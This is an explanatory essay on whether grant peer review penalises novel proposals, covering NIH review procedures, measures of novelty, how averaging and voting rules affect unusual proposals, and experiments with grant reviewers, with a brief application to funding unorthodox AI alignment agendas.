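# Reviewer conservatism and the novelty penalty in research funding

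## How research proposals are judged, and what counts as novel

Governments and foundations distribute most money for academic research through peer review. Scientists submit written proposals, other scientists in the field score them, and the funder pays for those with the highest scores. Most applicants are turned down. When *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) described the system, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, was funding fewer than one application in six. Applicants later abandoned between a third and a half of their rejected projects.

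Many scientists believe that this system favours safe, familiar proposals. Reviewer conservatism is a preference for proposals with few weaknesses over proposals with a small chance of a large success. A novelty penalty is a lower score, or a lower chance of funding, for more novel proposals when their other measured features are equal. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out that such complaints have appeared in Congressional testimony and in satirical editorials by prominent scientists, with surprisingly little evidence to support them. They add that an economist might want funders to limit scientists' appetite for risk.

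### One proposal before a panel and before one person

Suppose a biologist applies to NIH for money to test whether a common gut bacterium sets off an autoimmune disease of the thyroid, a question hardly anyone has worked on. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how NIH handles her application.

Her proposal goes to a panel of reviewers who discuss proposals and recommend which to fund. At least three of them read it closely, and each separately writes a critique and scores the work's likely overall impact from 1 (the best) to 9. She might get 2, 3 and 7, an average of 4, because two reviewers like the idea and the third thinks the bacterium is a false lead.

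That average largely determines whether the panel discusses the proposal. NIH panels usually discuss the better-scoring half of their applications, but a government shutdown in 2025 and then a record number of applications forced NIH to reduce that share. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications in the round for January 2027. Proposals in the middle third can still be funded, but their supporters cannot argue with their critics. If the panel discusses the biologist's proposal, every voting member then scores it, including those who wrote no critique. The average of these final scores is the panel mean.

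According to NIH (2025), about half of its institutes set a "payline", a score or rank below which they normally rejected proposals. It announced that institutes would stop relying on paylines from January 2026. Staff now draw up a funding plan based on the scores, the critiques and the institute's priorities and budget, and the institute's director decides. In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further and withhold the final scores from its own staff, who would learn only whether a proposal ranked in the top quarter, in the second quarter or below. The agency is taking comments until October 13.

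The same proposal could instead go to a single grantor, who can approve a grant without the agreement of other reviewers. He may ask a thyroid specialist for advice, perhaps the same one who would have given it a 7, but he can overrule that advice. He can fund the biologist if he thinks the idea is worth the money, or reject her proposal if he thinks the bacterium is a false lead, even if two colleagues are enthusiastic about it. Public agencies have tried this. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe a US National Science Foundation scheme that ran from 1990 to 2006, in which programme directors made awards without outside review.

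### Novelty, risk and distance

Novelty means how far a proposal departs from existing research, whether or not the departure is valuable. In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) distinguish novelty from originality, which also involves stimulating later work, and from breakthrough, which requires a major impact. Research can be new because it introduces a new element, as when scientists first described the virus SARS-CoV-2, or because it combines old ones, as when engineers joined electronics to a trackball to make the computer mouse. No database holds all knowledge from every field and period, so almost every measure captures newness relative to some chosen body of work.

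Research risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed and how much it will matter. It differs from novelty, though people often confuse the two, and Azoulay and Greenblatt give examples of the difference. When Marshall and Warren proposed that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion that blamed stress and acid. The idea was very new and their peers were sceptical, but it was easy to test. They looked for the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some himself. The attempts in the late 1970s to make insulin with recombinant DNA relied on fairly familiar science, because earlier work had already established the basic gene-splicing techniques. The project was still risky, because it was hard to get cells to produce the protein and fold it properly, and because rival teams were racing to do it first.

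A project can be important without being risky. By the time the Human Genome Project began, sequencing had advanced so far that success was very likely, and the results were widely expected to matter a great deal.

Intellectual distance is how little a reviewer's expertise overlaps with a proposal's content, so it depends on both the reviewer and the proposal. A thyroid surgeon and a microbiologist are at different distances from the gut-bacterium proposal, but it is equally novel whichever of them reads it. Boudreau and colleagues describe distance as looking across the frontier of knowledge, into a neighbour's specialism, and novelty as looking beyond the frontier.

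Interdisciplinary proposals draw on several fields, but many are routine. Epidemiologists and statisticians, for example, have worked together for generations. A split panel does not prove that an idea is new either. Earlier studies reviewed by Boudreau and colleagues found that scores sometimes vary more between reviewers than between proposals, so panels also disagree about ordinary work. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that radically new proposals are more controversial because they often lack the preliminary findings that could settle an argument. That is plausible, but a muddled methods section could just as easily produce scores of 2, 3 and 7.

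### How researchers count novelty

Testing whether reviewers penalise novelty requires measuring it across hundreds or thousands of proposals. In biomedicine the usual tool is the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a list of standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Professional indexers attach about a dozen to each paper. For an experiment with grant reviewers at a US medical school, Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to do the same for research proposals. They then listed every pair of keywords in each proposal and checked which pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

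A proposal with N keywords has N(N − 1)/2 keyword pairs, so one with 12 keywords has 66. If 6 of those pairs are new, the novel share is 9%. Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by this share.

The share of new pairs is sensitive to small changes in the keywords. Suppose the librarian adds a thirteenth keyword that has never appeared with any of the other 12. Now 18 of the 78 pairs are new, and the share rises from 9% to 23% even though the proposal hasn't changed.

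Other researchers judge novelty by the journals a paper cites, on the theory that an author who cites two journals rarely cited together is joining distant bodies of knowledge. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) describes two scores based on this idea. One, called U, compares how often a pair of journals occurs with how often it would occur by chance. Say the papers of one year contain a million pairs of references, of which 10,000 include journal A and 5,000 include journal B. By chance, A and B would appear together about 50 times (10,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If they were cited together 5 times, the "commonness" of the pair is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. The analyst calculates the commonness of every pair in a paper, takes the value at the 10th percentile, near the rare end, and converts it with a negative logarithm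 so that rarer pairs give a higher score.

The other score, W, counts only journal pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, and gives more weight to pairs whose journals have few neighbours in common. A new pair counts only if another paper cites the same two journals together within the next three years, so nobody can calculate W on the day a panel meets. Several of the European studies that Franzoni and Veugelers review measure the novelty of the applicant's earlier papers rather than the proposal, which reflects the person's habits and only indirectly the project.

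Novelty can also be measured from a paper's text. In *Beyond Citations* (2023), Arts, Melluso and Veugelers search titles and abstracts for words, phrases and word combinations that appear for the first time. According to Franzoni and Veugelers (Veugelers co-wrote both works), such measures identify Nobel Prize-winning papers better than citation-based ones do. Other measures calculate how far a whole text lies from its predecessors. In *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), a language model turns each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and an article counts as novel if it lies far from the 10 most similar articles of the previous two years. Those distances shrink over time simply because there are more articles to be close to. Comparing each article only with others from its own year corrects for this, but then the measure can't show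 whether a field as a whole is becoming more or less novel.

These numbers match what experts mean by "new" only loosely. Bornmann and colleagues used a service on which biomedical experts recommend papers and tag them, for example as a "new finding" or an interesting "hypothesis". A rise of one standard deviation in U was associated with a modest 7.47% increase in "new finding" tags, while W agreed with the experts on only some tags. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, used the same service with a different set of papers and found a slight negative association between U and the "new finding" tag. Their own measure, which combines three kinds of distance between MeSH terms, did better, but the differences were small. Papers without the "new finding" tag averaged 0.135, and papers with it scored 0.006 higher. These comparisons are also somewhat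 circular, because they rely on experts to judge novelty, and whether experts judge novelty fairly is in dispute.

The worked examples in Zhao and colleagues show that such a count can contradict common sense. A paper on reconstructing medical images has 6 keywords, which form 15 pairs, but it scores zero because none of the pairs is distant enough to count. A paper on estimating variance in images has 4 keywords and 6 pairs, 4 of which count. Zhao and colleagues explain its high score partly by the pairing of "Humans" with "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted", which few radiologists would consider unusual.

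Counts can also miss novel work. A new argument in old vocabulary contains no new pairs, and a new concept has no MeSH term until the library adds one, which Zhao and colleagues warn can take a while. They also pass on the criticism that journal-based scores may measure interdisciplinarity instead of novelty. A paper's references may have little to do with where its idea came from. Bornmann and colleagues cite interviews from their own field in which researchers traced the ideas behind their landmark papers to practical problems and talks with colleagues.

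### When a lower score is a mistake

A lower score for a novel project reflects bias only if the penalty is larger than the true difference in expected value. Suppose a funder could put a value on results, and reviewers scored projects in the same unit. A familiar project has a 50% chance of producing something worth 8, and a novel one has a 5% chance of producing something worth 60, so their expected values are 4 and 3. Reviewers who rate the novel project 1 point lower have penalised it correctly. If they rate it 3 points lower, 2 of those points are bias. If the novel project's result would be worth 100 instead of 60, its expected value rises to 5, and any penalty is bias.

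Nobody can do this calculation for real proposals because, as Boudreau and colleagues stress, a project's true quality is hard to establish even after the project is finished. In their experiment, the most novel proposals got lower scores, but the researchers could not rule out that these proposals were worth less on average.

Some penalty for novelty may be justified. Scientists may be overconfident about their own projects, in which case a sceptical reviewer is correcting an error. Franzoni and Veugelers, who want funders to take more risks, concede that many novel proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough. But a funder with hundreds of projects can absorb failures that would ruin a single laboratory, and other scientists can learn from failed experiments. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest looking at where the penalty falls. They study risk, but their reasoning is also relevant to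 novelty. When the applicant is a newcomer or the area is new, nobody has much basis for predicting what success would be worth, so trying the project has more value as exploration. If reviewers punish risk most in those cases, it is hard to argue that they are carefully weighing expected value.

### Unorthodox agendas in AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of its work belongs to research agendas, connected sets of questions and methods that a person or group pursues over several years. An unorthodox (or heterodox) agenda is a line of alignment research whose assumptions or methods most researchers and funders in the field do not share. Such an agenda need not be novel. It can have ten years of papers behind it and still rest on premises that most of the field rejects, and a text comparison against those papers would rate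 its next proposal as ordinary. So evidence about novelty penalties, most of it from biomedicine, applies only partly to these agendas. Someone with an unorthodox agenda can look for money in two ways. She can answer a request for proposals, a funder's public call for applications on listed topics, and have reviewers score her against the other applicants. Or she can try to convince one grantmaker who has the authority to approve a grant alone. The question is whether her chances are better with the one grantmaker and, if so, whether the projects funded that way deserve the money.

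## Why scoring and voting rules can work against unusual proposals

A novel proposal can fail in panel review even if no reviewer is biased against novelty. Reviewers give scores or votes, the funder combines these by some rule, and several economists have argued that the usual rules put unusual projects at a disadvantage. Their arguments rely on models that make assumptions, some of them shaky, about how reviewers think and how much they agree.

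### One score for two judgements

To judge a project's likely impact, a reviewer has to consider how much a success would be worth and how probable it is, but NIH and many other funders ask for a single overall score. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) argue in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that this puts risky projects at a disadvantage. For example, a project with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 and a project certain to produce a result worth 5 both have an expected value of 5. A reviewer who calculates correctly gives them the same score, so the funder can't tell which one might turn out to be a breakthrough.

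Giving equal scores to projects with equal expected values wouldn't penalize the riskier one, but Franzoni and Stephan argue that reviewers often don't calculate expected value. They may ignore a small chance of success, however large the potential benefit, because their main impression is that the project won't work. A reviewer who rounds a 5% chance down to zero gives the first project 0 instead of 5. When Franzoni and Stephan wrote, NIH reviewers scored five separate criteria and then chose an overall score with no formula to connect them, so nothing prevented this. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, reviewers in practice give a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact.

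A funder might also prefer the gamble. Twenty projects of either kind have an expected total value of 100. But if the projects are independent, 20 of the first kind have a 64% chance of producing at least one result worth 100 and a 36% chance of producing nothing. A funder that wants breakthroughs would choose the first kind if it could identify those projects from their scores.

Franzoni and Stephan propose asking reviewers to judge value and probability separately. A reviewer rates the value of the intended result from 0 to 100, estimates its probability, and does the same for any important by-product. A formula then multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. (The published formula also includes a term for the case in which both results occur. If each probability already covers that case, the formula counts it twice and overstates the score of projects with by-products.)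 The two example projects still score 5 each, but the funder can now also calculate how widely the outcomes spread. The standard deviation is about 22 for the gamble and 0 for the certain result.

A cautious funder could use the same number to avoid risky proposals, and Franzoni and Stephan suggest that ordinary grant programmes might do so. The method shows how risky a proposal is, but how a funder uses that information depends on its goals. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, acknowledged that nobody had yet used the method in real reviews.

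The formula also assumes that reviewers can estimate the probabilities. Franzoni and Stephan themselves cite IceCube as a case where they can't. IceCube is an observatory at the South Pole that uses sensors deep in the ice to detect neutrinos from outside the solar system. The team's original proposal assumed that the ice would be clear enough at a depth of about 500 metres, which was wrong by 1,000 metres. A reviewer could have put the probability at 20%, but that would have been a guess, and the formula treats it the same as a 20% based on a long record of similar experiments. For such projects, Franzoni and Stephan would rank proposals by potential value alone and pay for a small first stage to test whether the method works. IceCube started in much the same way, with $50,000 from the National Science Foundation under a scheme that required no outside review.

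### What happens when funders average

Suppose five reviewers score a proposal 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4, on a scale where higher is better. The average is 6, so the proposal loses to one that got five 7s. A funder that looks only at averages can't tell that two reviewers considered the proposal outstanding, because five 6s would give the same average.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to act as the funder and rank real, anonymised projects with invented reviewer scores. On average, the researchers accepted a mean score 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance, so they saw some disagreement among reviewers as a good sign. A proposal scored 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 6. At that rate, the variance is worth 0.6 points, which raises the proposal to the equivalent of 6.6. It would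 beat a proposal that averaged 6.5 with no disagreement, but would still lose to one with five 7s.

Even scientists who favor proposals that divide reviewers would leave most funding decisions unchanged. Carson and colleagues found that applying these scientists' preferences to four sets of scores reversed about 5% of decisions, or 10% if they used the preferences of the scientists who worked closest to each topic. When the scientists in the experiment had to cut a budget, they tended to drop the projects with the most divided scores. The experiment measured only what scientists prefer, so it doesn't show that divided scores predict better science.

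The case against averaging also depends on reviewers disagreeing more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, a 2013 analysis of a National Science Foundation pilot, assumes that they do. But Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over conventional ones. If the same is true of grant proposals, averaging still hurts controversial proposals, but many novel ones are not controversial.

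Reviewers may not express their disagreement in their scores. In the pilot that *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* examines, applicants reviewed one another's proposals and could earn a bonus for the quality of their reviews. The bonus discouraged them from supporting a risky proposal if they thought the group would disagree. A reviewer who wanted to give a 9 but expected her colleagues to give 4s had a reason to give a 5 instead.

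Defenders of averaging reply that it reduces noise. Suppose each reviewer's score equals the proposal's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of five independent scores then has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the five scores will exceed the true quality by about 2.3 points on average. A funder that looks for enthusiastic reviewers will therefore often find ones who overrated the proposal by mistake.

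A golden ticket lets one reviewer have one proposal funded against the rest of the panel. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, comparing ways to fill extra places equal to 10% of the papers it accepted. Papers chosen by average score later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing by one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as a lottery, which weakens the case for golden tickets. But these were finished papers, so the reviewers didn't have to guess whether the work would succeed, and Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the papers. Wang also inferred enthusiasm from the gap between the top two scores, and a reviewer who can use a golden ticket only once would presumably choose more carefully.

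Averaging reviewers' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. If every reviewer marks novel proposals down by 1 point, the average is also 1 point too low, and that penalty affects the ranking more because there is less random error to offset it. Suppose a novel and a conventional proposal are equally good, and reviewers make the errors described above. The novel one scores higher 36% of the time with a single reviewer, but only 21% of the time when five reviewers' scores are averaged.

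### How many people have to say yes

Voting rules can also enlarge the novelty penalty. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which two people must both approve a project with organisations in which either can approve it alone. The paper is about bureaucracies and markets, but the arithmetic also applies to grants. If each person approves a project with probability p, and they judge independently, it passes with probability p² when both must agree and p(2 − p) when one is enough. For p = 0.3, that is 9% against 51%. If people apply the same standards under both rules, more good projects and more bad ones pass when one approval is enough.

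Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to committees of n people in which at least k must approve. A proposal's chance of passing is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j from k to n, where p is the probability that each member approves it and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Suppose each reviewer approves a good conventional proposal with probability 0.6, an equally good novel one with probability 0.3, and a weak novel one with probability 0.1. Their chances of passing under four rules are as follows.

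| Who has to approve | Good conventional proposal | Good novel proposal | Weak novel proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five reviewers | 68% | 16% | 1% |
| One grantor, deciding alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Two of five reviewers | 91% | 47% | 8% |
| Any one of five grantors | 99% | 83% | 41% |

Each reviewer gives the good novel proposal half the chance of the conventional one. The majority panel gives it less than a quarter of the conventional one's chance, because majority voting makes any chance below 50% smaller and any chance above 50% larger. A lone grantor, who in this example is one of the same reviewers deciding alone, leaves the individual penalty unchanged. This is better for the novel applicant than the panel, but it doesn't correct the prejudice (if it is one) that he shares with the other reviewers. The penalty shrinks much only when there are several independent grantors,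 and then 41% of the weak novel proposals are funded too.

The panel reduces a novel proposal's relative chances this much only when approval is unlikely. If each reviewer approved conventional proposals with probability 0.8 and novel ones with probability 0.7, a majority of five would approve 94% of conventional proposals and 84% of novel ones. The novel proposal's chances relative to a conventional one would be about the same as with a single reviewer. But most grant applications fail, so the first example is probably closer to real competitions.

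Requiring two votes out of five does better than the lone grantor on every measure in the table, passing more of the good proposals of both kinds and slightly fewer of the weak ones. A funder that wants to support more novel proposals could therefore keep the panel and require fewer votes, rather than hand the decision to one person.

The number of votes a proposal should need depends on how much a good novel project is worth. If 10 of 100 novel proposals are good, a five-member panel that requires a majority would fund, on average, 1.6 of the good ones and 0.8 of the weak ones. Requiring only two votes would fund 4.7 good and 7.3 weak proposals, and letting any one of five grantors approve a proposal would fund 8.3 good and 36.9 weak ones. If a good project gains as much as a weak one wastes, the majority rule is best. If it gains a little more than twice as much, requiring two votes is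 better than requiring three. Requiring one vote is better than requiring two only if a good project gains more than about eight times what a weak one wastes. People who expect novel research to produce breakthroughs will readily believe that it does, while those who think most novel research leads nowhere will also doubt that 10 of the 100 proposals are good.

All these percentages apply only if the funder can pay for every proposal that passes, which it usually can't. Sah and Stiglitz show that when the number of projects is fixed, people who can each approve a project alone have to be stricter. Even with money to spare, they have reason to be stricter, because each knows that nobody will check her decision and that some of the proposals she sees have already been rejected elsewhere. If all five grantors halved their approval rates, the good novel proposal's chance of approval would fall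 from 83% to 56%, and the weak one's from 41% to 23%.

Having several grantors also helps less if they don't judge independently. Suppose that all five hold the same opinion half the time and otherwise judge independently as before. The good novel proposal's chance with at least one of the five falls to 57%, the conventional proposal's falls to 79%, and the gap between them grows from 16 points to 23. If the grantors always agree, the gap is 30 points, the same as with a single grantor. Shared opinions make the majority panel less harsh, because it then decides more like one person, and the good novel proposal's chance there rises from 16% to 23%. Five grantors who trained in the same laboratories and consult the same thyroid specialist may give a proposal no better chance than one grantor would.

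### When the project could do harm

So far, the only loss considered from a weak project has been its grant. Franzoni and Stephan make the same assumption about most research. They argue that an investor can lose money in finance, but most failed science merely leaves knowledge where it was. They accept that there are exceptions, and one appears in their history of cancer immunotherapy. Several experimental antibodies caused serious side effects, which in some cases threatened the lives of healthy people.

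If a project could harm others and any one of several funders can start it, the most optimistic funder decides whether it goes ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no funder is reckless. Suppose a project would do 1 unit of net harm, and each funder estimates its value with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. A funder who supports anything that looks beneficial will support this project 16% of the time. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 58%. A majority vote of the five would approve it only 3% of the time.

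One remedy is a higher bar, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model. If each funder supported a project only when it appeared to do at least 1 unit of good, the chance that any of the five would support the harmful one would drop to 11%. Funders could also ask one another why they had turned a project down. But a higher bar also keeps out good unusual projects, and funders who discuss every application soon stop being independent. These drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits when the worst outcome is a wasted grant. There is a good case for letting several sceptics overrule one enthusiast, however, if a mistake could injure people who had no say in the decision.

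### Judging research before it happens

Rules for choosing among proposals also affect which proposals scientists write. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a 2021 article by Gross and Bergstrom on how the timing of review affects risk-taking. They argue that scientists are discouraged from risky projects when a funder judges the proposal before the work is done (ex ante review), and encouraged to try them when a journal judges the finished paper (ex post review).

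A simple example shows how the timing of review could matter. Reviewers think a novel project has a 5% chance of producing something worth 60, for an expected value of 3, and they prefer a familiar project with an expected value of 4. The applicant knows her own laboratory and puts the chance at 30%, for an expected value of 18. If the reviewers decide before the work, only their estimate counts, and she gets no funding. If they judged her after the work, they would see the result, and their earlier doubts might even make it more impressive, so she could act on her own estimate. This helps science only if she knows something the reviewers don't and isn't merely overconfident.

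Some scientists get round the problem by doing part of the work before they apply. Franzoni and Stephan describe how researchers use money from an existing grant to produce early results for the next one. When NIH was funding work on protein structure, which required a crystal of the protein, applicants used to say "no crystal, no grant." Only people who already have a grant can do this, so judging proposals before the work is done is probably hardest on newcomers with unusual ideas.

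In 2024 Gross and Bergstrom examined a conflict between rewarding scientists for hard work and encouraging them to take risks. Funders and universities can't easily see how hard a scientist works, so they reward the results they can see. Suppose a scientist needs an average reward of at least 1 unit to make a year of hard work worthwhile. If a familiar project succeeds 90% of the time when she works hard, a reward of about 1.1 for success is enough. For a novel project that succeeds 5% of the time, the reward would have to be 20. Scientific careers seldom offer that much more for success on a novel project. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Stephan compares the situation to figure skating, where women attempt few quadruple jumps because the extra points don't make up for the risk of a fall. A funder could pay a salary whatever the outcome, but then it would have trouble telling whether a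 project failed because of bad luck or lack of effort.

Like a panel, a single grantmaker usually has to decide before the work is done, and if the project fails he may not know whether to blame the idea or the scientist. He has an advantage over a panel only if he can judge the applicant well enough to trust her 30% estimate, or is willing to accept repeated failures that a committee would have to explain.

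## Experiments with grant reviewers

The voting rules described above hurt novel proposals most if individual reviewers already dislike them. It is hard to tell from ordinary competitions whether they do, because a funder may send its strangest proposals to its strictest reviewers or to its most sympathetic ones. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning reviewers to proposals at random. But researchers can't assign novelty at random, because it is part of a proposal's content, so even in a good experiment they may attribute low scores to novelty when reviewers actually disliked some other feature.

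### A competition for ideas

Boudreau and colleagues counted new keyword pairs in research proposals submitted to a real competition at a US medical school. The school had $1 million for seed grants for research on endocrine disease, and it began with a round that asked only for ideas. It received 150 proposals, 72 of them from the university's own researchers. Each proposal had a single author and was about six pages long. The top 12 applicants won $2,500 each, and their ideas became the basis of the call for the seed grants.

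The researchers invited 180 of the school's most published faculty members to review the proposals, and 142 accepted. About a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. The reviewers had published 101 papers each on average, roughly ten times as many as the applicants.

Boudreau and colleagues randomly divided the proposals into 10 sets of 15 and randomly assigned each reviewer one set. This produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, or about 14 reviewers per proposal. The competition was triple-blind: reviewers didn't know who the applicants or the other reviewers were, and applicants didn't know who reviewed their proposals. Reviewers worked alone, with no panel meeting, and scored each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 (the lowest) to 10.

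The scores averaged 5.7 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation, and differences in reviewers' generosity explained 19%.

Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so the experiment could show how a reviewer's expertise affects the score. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers and ranked the pairs from closest to most distant. The most distant reviewers scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones did, after adjustment for proposal quality and reviewer generosity. That difference is more than twice its standard error of 0.33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Nearly every reviewer showed the same tendency, so a few jealous specialists can't explain it.

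Specialists are harsher on work in their own specialism. If every proposal in a competition goes to equally close reviewers, this puts no applicant at a disadvantage. If some proposals go to specialists and others to outsiders, those reviewed by outsiders have an advantage of up to one point, and an unusual proposal with no obvious specialists might benefit. Boudreau and colleagues note that the economist Danielle Li found something close to the opposite at NIH, where proposals that cited members of the panel were more likely to win a grant. But NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and talk to one another, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

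When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the scores of the closest experts only, each proposal moved by 31.8 places on average, compared with about 50 places for two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals. Some of this movement is noise, since a few scores are less reliable than 14. But when the researchers corrected the experts' scores for generosity and distance, the experts' ranking of the best proposals moved further from everyone else's. If noise were the only difference, the correction should have brought the rankings closer together. The researchers conclude that experts notice differences between good proposals that other people miss.

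### How large the novelty penalty was

The novelty penalty initially appeared very small. Across all 2,130 pairs, the correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, which corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a point between the least and the most novel proposal.

Boudreau and colleagues found the penalty after adjusting for the reviewer, the keywords and their number, the applicant's publications and citations, and the proposal's length, references, figures and introduction. This analysis covers 689 of the pairs, because they had applicants' records only for submissions from inside the university. The most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), enough to take a proposal from the average score of 5.7 down to about 3. The estimated penalty was 3.10 points when they added more detail about the applicants' records and 2.80 when they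 included the reviewer's distance.

*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the analysis, helps explain why adjusting makes such a difference. Proposals with more keywords got higher scores and also tended to have a larger share of new keyword pairs, so the benefit of having many keywords hid part of the penalty for novelty. Holding the number of keywords constant increased the estimated penalty by more than half. That is far less than the tenfold increase from the raw comparison to the published estimate, so most of the increase must come from the other adjustments and the smaller sample.

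There are good reasons to trust the adjusted estimate. The adjustments explain almost as much of the variation in scores as a model that gives every proposal its own average, which leaves little variation for hidden differences in quality to explain. Adding further adjustments also barely changed the result. But the 689 scores belong to at most 72 proposals, and the model adjusts separately for each keyword. With so many adjustments and so few proposals, the estimate for one feature can easily include the effect of another. Some of the other estimates are hard to believe, such as a 1.12-point drop in score for each figure in a proposal and a 1.85-point rise for an introductory section.

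The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the least novel, slightly more novelty was associated with higher scores. Reviewers apparently prefer moderate novelty, so this result gives applicants with moderately unusual proposals little reason to worry.

The working paper also estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowers a proposal by 4.5 percentile ranks, or about 7 places out of 150. This figure is easily confused with the published estimate, which ranks proposals by novelty and compares the least novel with the most novel. The working paper instead uses the raw share of new keyword pairs, and it includes all 2,130 scores. It estimates a penalty of 2.21 points for a move from a share of 0 to a share of 1, but no proposal had a share above 0.47, so the estimated difference between the least and most novel proposals is only about 1 point.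 It also found an almost linear relationship between novelty and score, with no sharp drop for the most novel fifth.

Estimates of the penalty in this competition are about 1 point or about 2.7 points, depending on the measure, the sample and the adjustments. Every estimate shows a penalty, so it is fairly likely that reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores than similar conventional ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

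### Noise, self-interest or misjudgement

Boudreau and colleagues tested three explanations for their results. One was that unfamiliar proposals are harder to judge. If so, reviewers would make larger errors in both directions, and the scores of novel proposals would be more spread out but no lower on average. Instead, novel proposals scored lower on average, and reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel fifth of the proposals than about the others.

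This result weakens the case against averaging reviewers' scores, because that case depends partly on novel proposals dividing reviewers. A funder could not have found the novel proposals by looking for disagreement in these scores.

Self-interest is another possible explanation, since a reviewer might want to protect the theory on which she built her career. She should then be hardest on novel proposals close to her own work, because those threaten her most. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this. Close and distant reviewers penalised novelty about equally, and a reviewer's seniority and gender made no difference to how distance affected her scores. But the standard error on the comparison of close and distant reviewers was 1.06 points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of self-interest. Specialists were, however, harsher on all proposals near their own work,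 including conventional ones that posed no threat to it, which counts against self-interest.

The researchers favour a third explanation, bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited knowledge and attention rely on habits of thought that work well on familiar problems. An expert who reads a very new idea interprets it with the concepts she already has, and is likely to misunderstand it. This can also explain why specialists are harsh. Anyone can see the value of curing a disease, but it may take a specialist to notice that the proposed assay won't work.

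Of the three, bounded rationality fits the results best, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The researchers didn't ask reviewers how they had understood the novel proposals or show that reviewers had misunderstood them. The theory could also have explained higher scores from specialists than from outsiders, since specialists might see merits that outsiders miss. The working paper has somewhat better evidence. In it, the reviewers with the most publications penalised novelty more than others did, but slightly less when the proposal was close to their own field. If misunderstanding causes the penalty, the penalty should be smaller when reviewers know the subject well. The published paper doesn't include this test.

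The reviewers could also have been right, if very novel projects are worth less on average. Boudreau and colleagues concede this, but reply that the results of novel projects vary more, so scores that reflected true value should vary more too. This reply isn't convincing, because reviewers can agree on a project's expected value even when its outcome is very uncertain. If fourteen reviewers all thought a project had a 5% chance of producing something worth 60, and scored it accordingly, their scores would be identical.

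Reviewers also rated each proposal's feasibility, and the working paper found that these ratings accounted for 23% of the penalty. That share reflects a belief that novel projects are less likely to work, which may well be true. The rest of the penalty remained when reviewers considered proposals equally feasible. It could reflect bias or a correct judgement that many odd combinations of topics lead to nothing important.

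The organisers had asked applicants for "out of the box" ideas, and according to the working paper, reviewers who saw this message would have known that the school wanted them. The novelty penalty might therefore be even larger in an ordinary competition, where reviewers don't have this encouragement. But the request may also have attracted more poorly developed proposals than usual, and reviewers may have been right to mark those down.

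The reviewers in this experiment worked alone, so the novelty penalty can't have come from panel discussion or voting. If the penalty is a mistake, a single grantor with a similar background would probably make it too. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about the limits of their knowledge and showing them a statistic for each proposal's novelty. They also mention giving scientists more freedom in how they spend their grants, but admit this would help only if scientists judge their own novel ideas better than reviewers do, which the experiment didn't test.

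### When reviewers see one another's scores

On a real panel, reviewers learn what their colleagues think and can change their minds. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Guinan and Lakhani from the earlier experiment, studies one part of this process through experiments in two competitions at a US medical school. In one, entrants proposed medical problems that computational analysis could help solve, for prizes of $500 or $1,000. The other offered five grants of up to $50,000 for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. Across both competitions, 369 reviewers from seven universities completed 761 reviews of 97 proposals.

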